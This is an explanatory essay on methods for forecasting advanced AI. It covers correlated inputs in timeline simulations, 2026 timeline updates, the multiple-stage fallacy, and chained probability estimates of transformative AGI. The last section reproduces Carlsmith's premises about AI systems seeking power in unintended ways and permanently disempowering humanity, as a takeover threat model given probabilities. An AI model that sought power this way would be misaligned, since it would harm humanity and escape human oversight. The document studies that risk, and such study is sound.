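There are two reasons for the rise. Some inputs, such as how much research gains from automation, speed up progress both before and after the superhuman coder. The simulation also builds in correlations between the inputs for how quickly AI improves at coding and those for how quickly it improves at research taste. Suppose a tenth of all runs reach the superhuman coder in 2027. Treating timelines and takeoff as independent would give a 1.7% chance of an early arrival followed by a very fast takeoff, while the simulation would give 3.5%. Governments and companies would have the least time to react in this case, and assuming independence makes it look about half as likely.

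Kokotajlo was not sure that the correlation should be positive. If the milestone arrives late, the world will have far more computing power by then, and progress afterwards might be extremely fast. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the November 2026 evidence of fast automation is a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner and a moderate reason to expect runaway progress after it. If one report can move a forecaster's estimates of both in the same direction, the errors in those estimates are positively correlated, regardless of how stockpiled compute affects progress.

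### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project now updates its forecasts every few months. Its main milestone has become the automated coder, an AI system that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. This milestone is slightly less demanding than the superhuman coder.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Their medians moved about a year and a half earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 had shifted two of Kokotajlo's inputs in the same direction, through both its measured horizon and the impression it made on him.

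Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then added two ways of estimating the effective compute that an automated coder needs. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They also published a simple version of the uplift method with three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, which gives

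wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The ratio is 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

| Estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | about May 2030 |
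| Uplift now is 4, the average that Anthropic staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

Present uplift is the most important input, and nobody has measured it well. Kokotajlo's estimates of present uplift and its doubling time both draw on surveys of Anthropic's staff, so an error in those surveys can affect both. If employees always overstate the gain from AI by the same factor, the estimate of present uplift is too high but the doubling time is right. If they overstate it more as excitement grows, the estimated doubling time is also too short, and both errors make the forecast date too early.

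### Three methods that share a model

The three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues called somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo went further, describing the three answers as independent and becoming slightly more confident because of them.

Each method estimates only how much effective compute an automated coder needs. All three use the same projection of how fast effective compute will grow, including how much AI speeds up research. If that projection is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction and will still agree.

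Suppose the shared projection typically causes an error of two years, and each method adds an unrelated error of six months. The three dates would usually fall within about a year of each other, even though each would typically be off by about two years. Averaging them would reduce the typical error only from 2.06 years to 2.02. If the three methods had independent errors of the same total size, averaging would reduce it to 1.19.

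The same person also chose the inputs. Every method needs a threshold for the time horizon, revenue or uplift at which a company could do without human programmers, and no data can settle it. Small changes in judgement move the date a long way. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed that the leading company's revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold, because they expected growth to slow. At sixfold growth, a revenue threshold ten times higher delays the milestone by 15 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

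The agreement isn't worthless. The revenue method could have given 2045, and that would have shown that something was wrong. But the three authors, each using all three methods in the same model and then adjusting the result, ended up much further apart than Kokotajlo's three methods did:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
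| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians differ by more than two years and the 90th percentiles by forty. A reader who saw only Kokotajlo's methods, which agree with each other, would badly underestimate how much the forecast depends on who chooses the inputs.

### Adjusting by hand and grading the scenario

All three authors adjust the simulation's answer before publishing a personal forecast. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he cut these to 60% and 80%. Giving the model three-quarters of the weight and an unspecified alternative one-quarter produces the same correction if the alternative gives a 30% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2035. Writing the adjustment this way lets other people dispute the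 weights and the alternative's probabilities.

Lifland has usually adjusted towards later dates, reasoning that unknown mistakes in a model are more likely to make its forecasts too early. In December 2025 this moved the median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032. The old model's mistakes had in fact been in that direction. Kokotajlo also moved the median later, by a year, but raised the probabilities at both extremes, to 9% for AI transforming events by the end of 2026 and 6% for no human-level AI by 2050. Widening both ends is the safer correction for overconfidence, because nobody knows whether the next mistake will make a forecast too early or too late.

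The forecasters also discovered in 2026 that they had not agreed on what they were forecasting. Their published material implied that they allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some had assumed no slowdown. Since August, the forecasts have been conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

AI 2027 made enough dated predictions for its authors to grade them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Combining categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026, with more data and some old predictions removed, the authors' estimate was 70% to 90%.

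Kokotajlo used the grading as a further check. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. These dates were close to those from the other methods, and Kokotajlo moved the forecast a month earlier. But stretching a scenario by a constant factor keeps the relative spacing of its later milestones, which came from the same group's judgement. The grade also averages over things as different as data centre construction and benchmark scores. The group estimated that the speed-up of AI research, the input on which the rest of the scenario depends most, lagged far behind most of the other measures. They explain its low grade partly by having since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start.

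### The November 2026 revision

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace even the best human ones, at some point in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Lifland's median for the easier automated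 coder milestone had been 2030. A reader of the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* had asked how much each new data point could swing the estimates, and in this case the answer was more than two years.

The largest correction of December 2025 reduced the early help from AI and moved the date two years later. If METR is right, that correction went too far. The authors could not settle on an explanation. A 4% event happens occasionally, so one surprise can't show by itself that the ranges were too narrow. The estimate of 1.7 could also be too high.

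They used the new evidence mainly by keeping the old model and discarding every run that didn't match the evidence. The runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because that implied slower growth than most of the surviving runs had. Filtering is a sound way to update a simulation, and it keeps the links between inputs. But with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of runs would have reached 1.7 at all. The new forecast therefore depends on the tail of the old one, where the assumed shapes of the distributions matter most. It also treats 1.7 as exact, although METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3.

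The simpler methods in the update gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods again share sources, mainly METR's assessment and Anthropic's reports about its own work. Two critics question these sources, and a third asks why forecasters rely so heavily on them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that Anthropic has also given its researchers much more compute for experiments, as a company should if AI makes them more productive. If that compute were at twice its trend level, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. AI would then account for a factor of 2 ÷ 1.24, or about 1.6, which is close to 1.7. Experiment compute would have to rise much more for this objection to change the forecast by itself.

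Tadepalli's doubts about the staff surveys carry more weight. Anthropic employees reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for frontier AI over an older model, the median answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The companies may differ, and the surveys asked different questions, but a timeline that takes the current speed-up from one survey could move by years if it used the other.

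The time horizon has a similar problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. That gap is five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. If the threshold for an automated coder refers to real work, using the benchmark horizon makes the automated coder look about 20 months closer than it is. If the forecaster chose the threshold with the benchmark's easier tasks in mind, the threshold already includes some of the correction.

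In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and wonders why people's forecasts were so sensitive to one set of points on a graph when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Any model that depends heavily on a single measured input has this problem, because a new measurement of that input will move the whole forecast even if it adds little to what other evidence already suggested.

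### A checklist for a simulated timeline

Someone building or judging such a model can find most of these problems without new data:

- List the inputs that have no range, including constants in the code. Give each one a range and see whether the date moves.
- Vary every input across its range and note the two or three that move the date most. Look for better evidence on those first.
- Try an absurd target or starting point. If the date barely changes, the shape of the curve is deciding it, and the forecast should include runs with other shapes.
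- Run the model backwards and compare it with years for which there are records.
- Write down the source of each input and who chose it. Where several inputs share a source, draw their errors together in the simulation.
- When two methods agree, list what they have in common. Only the remaining parts can confirm each other.
- Publish the simulation's answer next to the adjusted one, with a reason for each adjustment, and state whether the forecast allows for deliberate slowdowns.

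## Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps

Some forecasts ask whether something will happen at all, or whether it will have happened by a certain year. To get a probability, forecasters often list the steps that the outcome requires, estimate the chance of each step and multiply, as Joe Carlsmith did with six premises about the danger of power-seeking AI. They rely on the chain rule:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

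The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) ÷ P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives the rule for two steps. Treating "A and B" as a single event extends the rule to a third step, and later steps can be added the same way.

The forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step in a world where all the earlier steps succeeded. That world usually differs from today's in other ways too, because something made those steps succeed. For example, a new company that has built a prototype, found customers and raised money probably has good managers, who also make its next step more likely to succeed.

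### Five steps in two worlds

Suppose an outcome needs five steps, and conditions are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each step has a 90% chance of success in favourable conditions and a 30% chance in unfavourable ones, and the steps are independent once the conditions are fixed. Each step's average chance of success is 60%, and multiplying the five 60% chances together gives 7.8%. But all five steps succeed 59% of the time in favourable conditions and 0.2% of the time in unfavourable ones, so the true probability is 29.6%, nearly four times as high.

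The chain rule gives the right answer if the forecaster learns from each success. After one success, the chance that the world is favourable is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The second step then succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which also happens to be 75%.

| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, given the earlier successes | Chance that the step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
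| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 29.6%. A forecaster who gives the fifth step a 60% probability is underconfident about that step, but the resulting 7.8% for the whole chain is overconfident because it is too close to zero.

A forecaster who knows the steps are related can still adjust too little. Moving each step's probability only halfway from 60% to the correct figure gives a product of 16%. The error also grows with the number of steps. With ten steps in the same two worlds, the naive product is 0.6% and the true probability is 17%.

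Success at one step can also make the next less likely. If rapid progress in AI alarms governments, they are less likely to leave it alone once the technical steps have succeeded. Multiplying unconditional probabilities then overestimates the chance that every step succeeds.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for forecasting elections, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president, which Trump went on to win. The article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

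Events with a 2% chance do happen, so the result alone proves little. The conditional probabilities are more informative. By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out at the time that prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave Trump a 74% chance. Silver's numbers did not account for what four successes would reveal about the candidate.

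By March the traders had also seen how Trump won, so the 74% is not exactly the figure Silver should have used in August. Using it would not have fixed the forecast by itself, because multiplying 74% for the last two stages together by 50% for each of the first four gives only 4.6%. To reach 12%, Silver would also have had to give each of the first four stages about 63%.

Silver's own explanation was different. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver regretted presenting "subjective odds" as percentages without a statistical model behind them. He had little history to build a model on, since the current nomination process dates only from 1972. Silver later thought that 10% to 12% would have been a better starting estimate. All six to eight comparable earlier candidates had lost, and Laplace's rule of succession gives the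 next such candidate a 1/8 chance after six losses and a 1/10 chance after eight.

Wang (2016), who had forecast the race from polls alone, doubts in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that this revision means much. He suspects that Silver would not have revised the number if Trump had lost. That suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to any forecaster who finds a better method only after learning the outcome.

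Silver's temperament may also have affected his estimates. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he had once criticised experts for being too dismissive of Herman Cain, another outsider, whose campaign collapsed a month later. Silver said he "over-learned" the lesson when Trump ran. If so, one outlook lowered all six estimates together. The factors of a compute forecast can have correlated errors of this kind too.

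### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, and divided the fallacy into three mistakes.

- People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even those who know better find it hard to adjust far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen would.
- They overlook other ways to reach a stage, so they count some steps as necessary that aren't.
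- They prefer middling probabilities such as 50% or 70%. With enough stages, the product then becomes tiny whatever the event is, and a person who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

Forecasters can make the third mistake in good faith. If an event is 90% likely and a forecaster divides it into 20 necessary steps, the steps must average 99.5%. Someone who refuses to go above 95% for any step will get at most 36%. Yudkowsky points out that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk. In March 2016, the market's 74% for Trump's nomination implied roughly a 90% chance that he would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Few forecasters would have given such high numbers without the market.

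The chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong product means that at least one of the inputs was wrong or that the steps weren't all necessary. Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use this style of reasoning therefore goes too far. "Fallacy" is also a poor name for it, because it suggests that finding several stages in an argument is enough to refute it.

Yudkowsky called one of the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. The estimate concerned cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), pointed to a footnote in his original post which explained that every probability was conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, he had given a low probability to simulating a revived person being too expensive,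 because a world that had completed the earlier steps would probably have very cheap computers.

Kaufman accepted that people find it hard to absorb imagined surprises fully, and called this a reason to take such estimates less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave an example from Kaufman's numbers, which implied only about a 3% chance of successfully freezing a person and keeping the body frozen. If that succeeded, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would make almost every later step more likely too.

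Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers. They estimate what share of visitors open an account, what share of those try the product and what share of those pay. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can count how many people who complete one stage go on to complete the next, which gives it the conditional probabilities without anyone having to imagine a surprising outcome. Forecasters have no such counts for most steps towards advanced AI, so the method's success in business does not show that it works for AI forecasts.

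Neither side had much evidence about how the method performs on unprecedented events. Yudkowsky gave two examples, and nobody can yet check one of them, Kaufman's estimate. Kaufman reasonably asked for more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

### Optional steps and extra routes

A chain gives the probability that every listed step happens. If the outcome can happen without some of them, its probability is higher than the chain's. Silver's sixth stage turned out to be optional, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Dropping that stage would have doubled the forecast, from 1.6% to 3.1%.

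A forecaster can correct for this by adding the chance that a step fails but is bypassed to the chance that it succeeds. Suppose an outcome has three steps with a 60% chance each, given the earlier ones. The product is 21.6%. If there is a 30% chance of getting round any step that fails, the chance of getting past each step is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%, and the product rises to 37%.

But listing more routes can make an estimate too high, just as listing more steps can make it too low. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one leads there is 9.6%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 5% for any route, and so gives each one 5%, will arrive at 40%. Simply adding the ten 5% estimates would wrongly give 50%, and the error is even larger if the routes overlap. Tversky and Koehler's students made a similar mistake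 when estimating the probabilities of causes of death.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The most thorough forecast of this kind about AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It estimated the chance that by 2043 artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, taken as $25 an hour. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between roughly 10% and 45%.

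| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI as capable as a human costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
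| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The third step lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that running a program with the same needs on 2023 hardware would cost about $1 million an hour. Costs therefore had to fall by about five orders of magnitude. They expected hardware to provide at most two of those, so software had to provide the rest. Nobody knew how much computation an AGI would need, and they estimated an 80% chance that it would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Combining the uncertainties about software and hardware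 gave a probability of 16% for this step.

The fifth step's probability is also an average over an unknown, the number of silicon wafers required. They considered seven equally likely numbers, from under 100,000 to over a billion, and judged that industry would almost certainly produce enough for the smallest and almost certainly not for the largest. The average was 51%, and the final 46% also covers power plants. But this step is conditional on the third step's success, and AGI that is cheap to run probably needs fewer chips. If that ruled out the two largest numbers, the average for wafers would be 70%.

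Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten probabilities have a geometric average of 58%, meaning that ten steps at 58% each would also give 0.4%. The steps would have to average 79% to reach the least optimistic judge's 10%, and 92% to reach the most optimistic judge's 45%. Ten estimates that are each a little over a quarter too low would turn 10% into 0.4%.

### Their defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed Silver's forecast. They conceded that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had avoided both of the usual errors. They said they had described the steps generally enough to cover many routes to AGI and had made the probabilities conditional, several of which differed a lot from the unconditional ones. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but also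 expected more regulation, more engineered pandemics and a higher risk of war.

As a check, the two forecasters ran the chain for 2100 and got 41%. They dropped the step about fast learning, which no longer mattered with so much time, and raised the step about chips and electricity to 99%. This shows that the method can produce a large number and that they were willing to assign probabilities close to 1. It can't show that the probabilities for 2043 were properly conditional, because the same two people produced the 2100 figures using the same method.

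They also invited readers to change the numbers. Someone who thinks a group of steps will succeed or fail together can keep the lowest probability in the group and set the others to 100%. Doing this for the five technical steps leaves 16%, and multiplying by the 38% chance that nothing derails progress gives 6%. Correctly estimated conditional probabilities already account for such links, so a reader who makes this change must think the published numbers don't fully reflect them.

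### The objections

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected to the step about war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at 75%, for a 30% chance of derailment. Most of that 30% came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips. The critic pointed out that this step is conditional on the earlier ones, in which chip production expands massively, and that much of it would probably be outside Taiwan by then. One of the pair called this a great criticism and said that their odds might be too high because they had stayed too close to where chips are made today.

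The critic was right about the method, but the correction hardly changes the result. Raising the probability of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 85% increases the result from 0.40% to 0.49%. Ignoring war gives 0.57%, and ignoring all five kinds of derailment gives 1.1%.

The same critic pointed out that if the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then if they do happen, it will probably be just before the deadline, which leaves little time for a war to interrupt anything. The reply was that these steps should be read as "would succeed if nothing derailed progress". This reading makes the chain consistent, but it means AGI may not exist yet when a war starts, and part of the case for a high risk of war was that the existence of AGI would frighten rival governments.

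Other objections matter more because they concern the technical steps. One is that progress in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. Suppose the cost of AGI depends on five independent improvements, each with an even chance of beating its best guess. All five beat their best guesses only 3% of the time. But a target equal to the sum of the best guesses requires only a high enough total, which happens half the time if each improvement is symmetrically distributed on a log scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided this mistake within the third step by combining software and hardware into one distribution. Their first two steps still trade off against each other. A yes-or-no first step ignores when researchers find the algorithms, although finding them in 2028 would leave plenty of time for AGI to learn slowly and finding them in 2041 would leave almost none.

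The critic also pointed out that the chain included events that derail progress but left out events that speed it up, such as an international race, a boom in investment, or an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. Giving each of these a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise arrive later raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14.5%. One of the pair agreed that including such scenarios was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

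This is a real gap in the chain, but the 14.5% deserves no more trust than the 0.4%. Nobody has evidence for the 5%, and using 1% for each event would give 3.3%. An event that rescues a project running decades late is also much less likely than one that delays a project running just on time. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show how easily the choice of which futures to list can determine the answer. They describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which suggests a starting guess of 2 in 22, or 9%. They add that listing two futures without it and 20 with it would have suggested 91%.

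### The ten steps in 2026

Three years later, the first three steps look very different. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought something fundamental was missing from the algorithms. They cited the slow progress of self-driving cars, the failure of AI to replace radiologists and the unreliability of GPT-4. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Benchmark tasks are easier than real jobs, and most work isn't programming, but their 60% estimate for the algorithms now looks low.

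The concern behind the second step was that AGI might need 20 to 30 years of practice, one attempt after another, as humans do. That concern has turned out to be wrong for programming, where computers can run and check many attempts at once. It remains more plausible for skills that an AI system has to practise on people or physical objects. On the third step, companies now buy so much AI programming that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, which is hard to reconcile with a cost anywhere near $1 million an hour.

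Evidence on the other steps is weaker. AI's success at programming shows little about robots. Spending on the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, which suggests that investors will pay for many more chips. But a new chip factory still takes three to five years to build. The steps about regulation and deliberate delay are no more certain than before, and they matter more now that the technical steps look more likely.

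To see how much a shared cause matters, suppose a forecaster in 2026 raises the probabilities of the first three steps to 95%, 90% and 80%. These and the other numbers in the last two columns are illustrative.

| Step | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | First three steps raised | All steps reconsidered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Running cost | 16% | 80% | 80% |
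| Robots | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Chips and electricity | 46% | 46% | 90% |
| No derailment (five steps together) | 38% | 38% | 64% |
| Product | 0.4% | 7% | 33% |

In the middle column, the forecaster changes only the probabilities of steps with direct new evidence. But if AI can soon do the work of the best researchers, it will be able to help engineers with robots and factories for more than a decade before 2043. There will also be less time for a war or a pandemic to derail progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves say that anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years should substantially reduce the risks of derailment. In the last column, the forecaster halves or nearly halves each of those risks and also raises the probabilities of the steps about robots and chips. The answer is almost five times as high as in the middle column, and the whole change comes from one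 piece of news.

### Do people overrate or underrate long chains?

In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people overrated the chance of drawing red seven times in a row from a bag of mostly red marbles, which seems to contradict all this. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. If people overrate the chance that many things will all happen, writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities should correct the error. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made this argument for their method.

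The people in Bar-Hillel's experiment knew what was in the bag, so the draws were independent and multiplying gave the right answer. Suppose instead that all the marbles in the bag are the same colour, with red and blue equally likely. The chance of drawing red seven times in a row, if you put the marble back each time, is 50%, because if the first marble is red, the rest must be too. Someone who multiplies seven chances of 50% gets 0.8%.

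Forecasts about AI resemble the second bag more than the first, because the forecaster knows neither the chance of each step nor how quickly AI will advance overall. A gut estimate of the whole outcome may be too high because the story sounds plausible, while a written chain may be too low because the forecaster doesn't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier steps succeed. In the two-world example, a forecaster who stays near 60% for the whole chain overestimates by a factor of two, and one who multiplies underestimates by a factor of nearly four.

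Neither an initial estimate nor the product of the step probabilities is automatically the better forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a result somewhere below 10%, got 0.4% by multiplying, and trusted the 0.4%. A gap that large is a reason to look for the steps that caused it before choosing between the two numbers.

### How to test a chain

To check whether the probabilities in a chain are conditional, a forecaster can start with the last step. The forecaster imagines reading in a newspaper that all the earlier steps have succeeded, writes two sentences on how that probably happened, and then estimates the last step again. For Silver's chain, the newspaper would have reported that Trump had survived months of scrutiny, won early states and outlasted most rivals. If the new estimate is far from the original, the original was probably unconditional.

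Estimating the steps in a different order is another way to find mistakes, because P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(B) × P(A given B). Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI companies raise enough money for a huge data centre, and a 50% chance that they get the electricity if they have the money. The chance of both is then 30%. Asked in the other order, the same forecaster gives a 40% chance that they get the electricity and a 60% chance that they raise the money if they have the electricity, which makes 24%, so at least one of the four estimates is wrong.

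Next, the forecaster should check, for each step, whether the outcome could still happen if that step failed. If it could, the forecaster should either drop the step or add the probability of reaching the outcome another way. Two steps belong in a single estimate if extra success at one could make up for failure at the other, as with the software and hardware costs of AGI.

Merging neighbouring steps shows how much the answer depends on how the chain is split. The first three steps of the AGI chain amount to "AI can learn and do a human's work for $25 an hour", with a combined probability of 3.8%. A reader who would have given that sentence 30% without seeing the steps should find out which of the three causes the difference. Another useful check is to calculate the average probability the steps would need to change the conclusion. If a few more percentage points on each step would be enough,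 and nobody can judge the steps that precisely, the chain can't settle the question.

The next check is to build the opposite case in equal detail. If the chain lists the ways an outcome could fail, the opposite case lists the ways it could come about, each with a probability chosen just as carefully. The probabilities of the outcome and its failure must add up to 100%. If the two estimates add up to 60% or 140%, the forecaster has left something out, counted something twice or chosen middling numbers out of caution.

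If a single development, such as a sudden acceleration in AI research, would change the probabilities of several steps at once, it is usually easier to describe two or three scenarios, estimate the steps separately in each, and average the results, weighted by how likely each scenario is. This replaces a series of difficult conditional judgements with a few simpler ones. Forecasters who suspect that the whole list of steps is wrong should add a scenario for that too, because the product of ten probabilities can easily be smaller than the chance that the list is mistaken.

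## Uncertain step probabilities in estimates of AI risk

A forecaster can make each step in a chain properly conditional on the earlier ones and still not know whether a given step's probability is 40% or 80%. Carlsmith (2021) faced this problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, when he estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humans by 2070. He gave his own probability for each of six premises.

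| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
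| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Their geometric average is 61%, and an average of 68% would have given 10%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six numbers in the report unchanged.

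Carlsmith worried that all three mistakes behind the multiple-stage fallacy might affect his estimate. To allow for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, he suggested adding a percentage point or two. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He then recast both versions as ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe, and these gave about a 95% chance of avoiding it.

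Carlsmith doubted that this check removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Every future that meets the six premises also meets the three, so the short version should have given at least 5.1%, but it gave 4.6%. The gap is trivial, but it supports his doubt, and the two versions are clearly not independent estimates. He also pointed out that a short argument has its own bias, since it can hide how many things have to happen.

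When he used low values for every step, the answer was about 1%, and when he used high values, it was about 40%. Six steps averaging 46% would multiply to about 1%, and six averaging 86% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### Froolow's simulation

Carlsmith had tried drawing the six probabilities from ranges, but noted that this missed some of the correlations between them. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Froolow drew the probabilities from ranges more systematically, using a method that Sandberg and colleagues had applied to the Drake equation. Froolow entered the essay for a prize from the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at 15% and said that a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans.

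Froolow surveyed 42 people, recruited from online forums where AI risk is a common topic. Fourteen called themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence, set no deadline and excluded deliberate misuse.

| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
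| Safe versions are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
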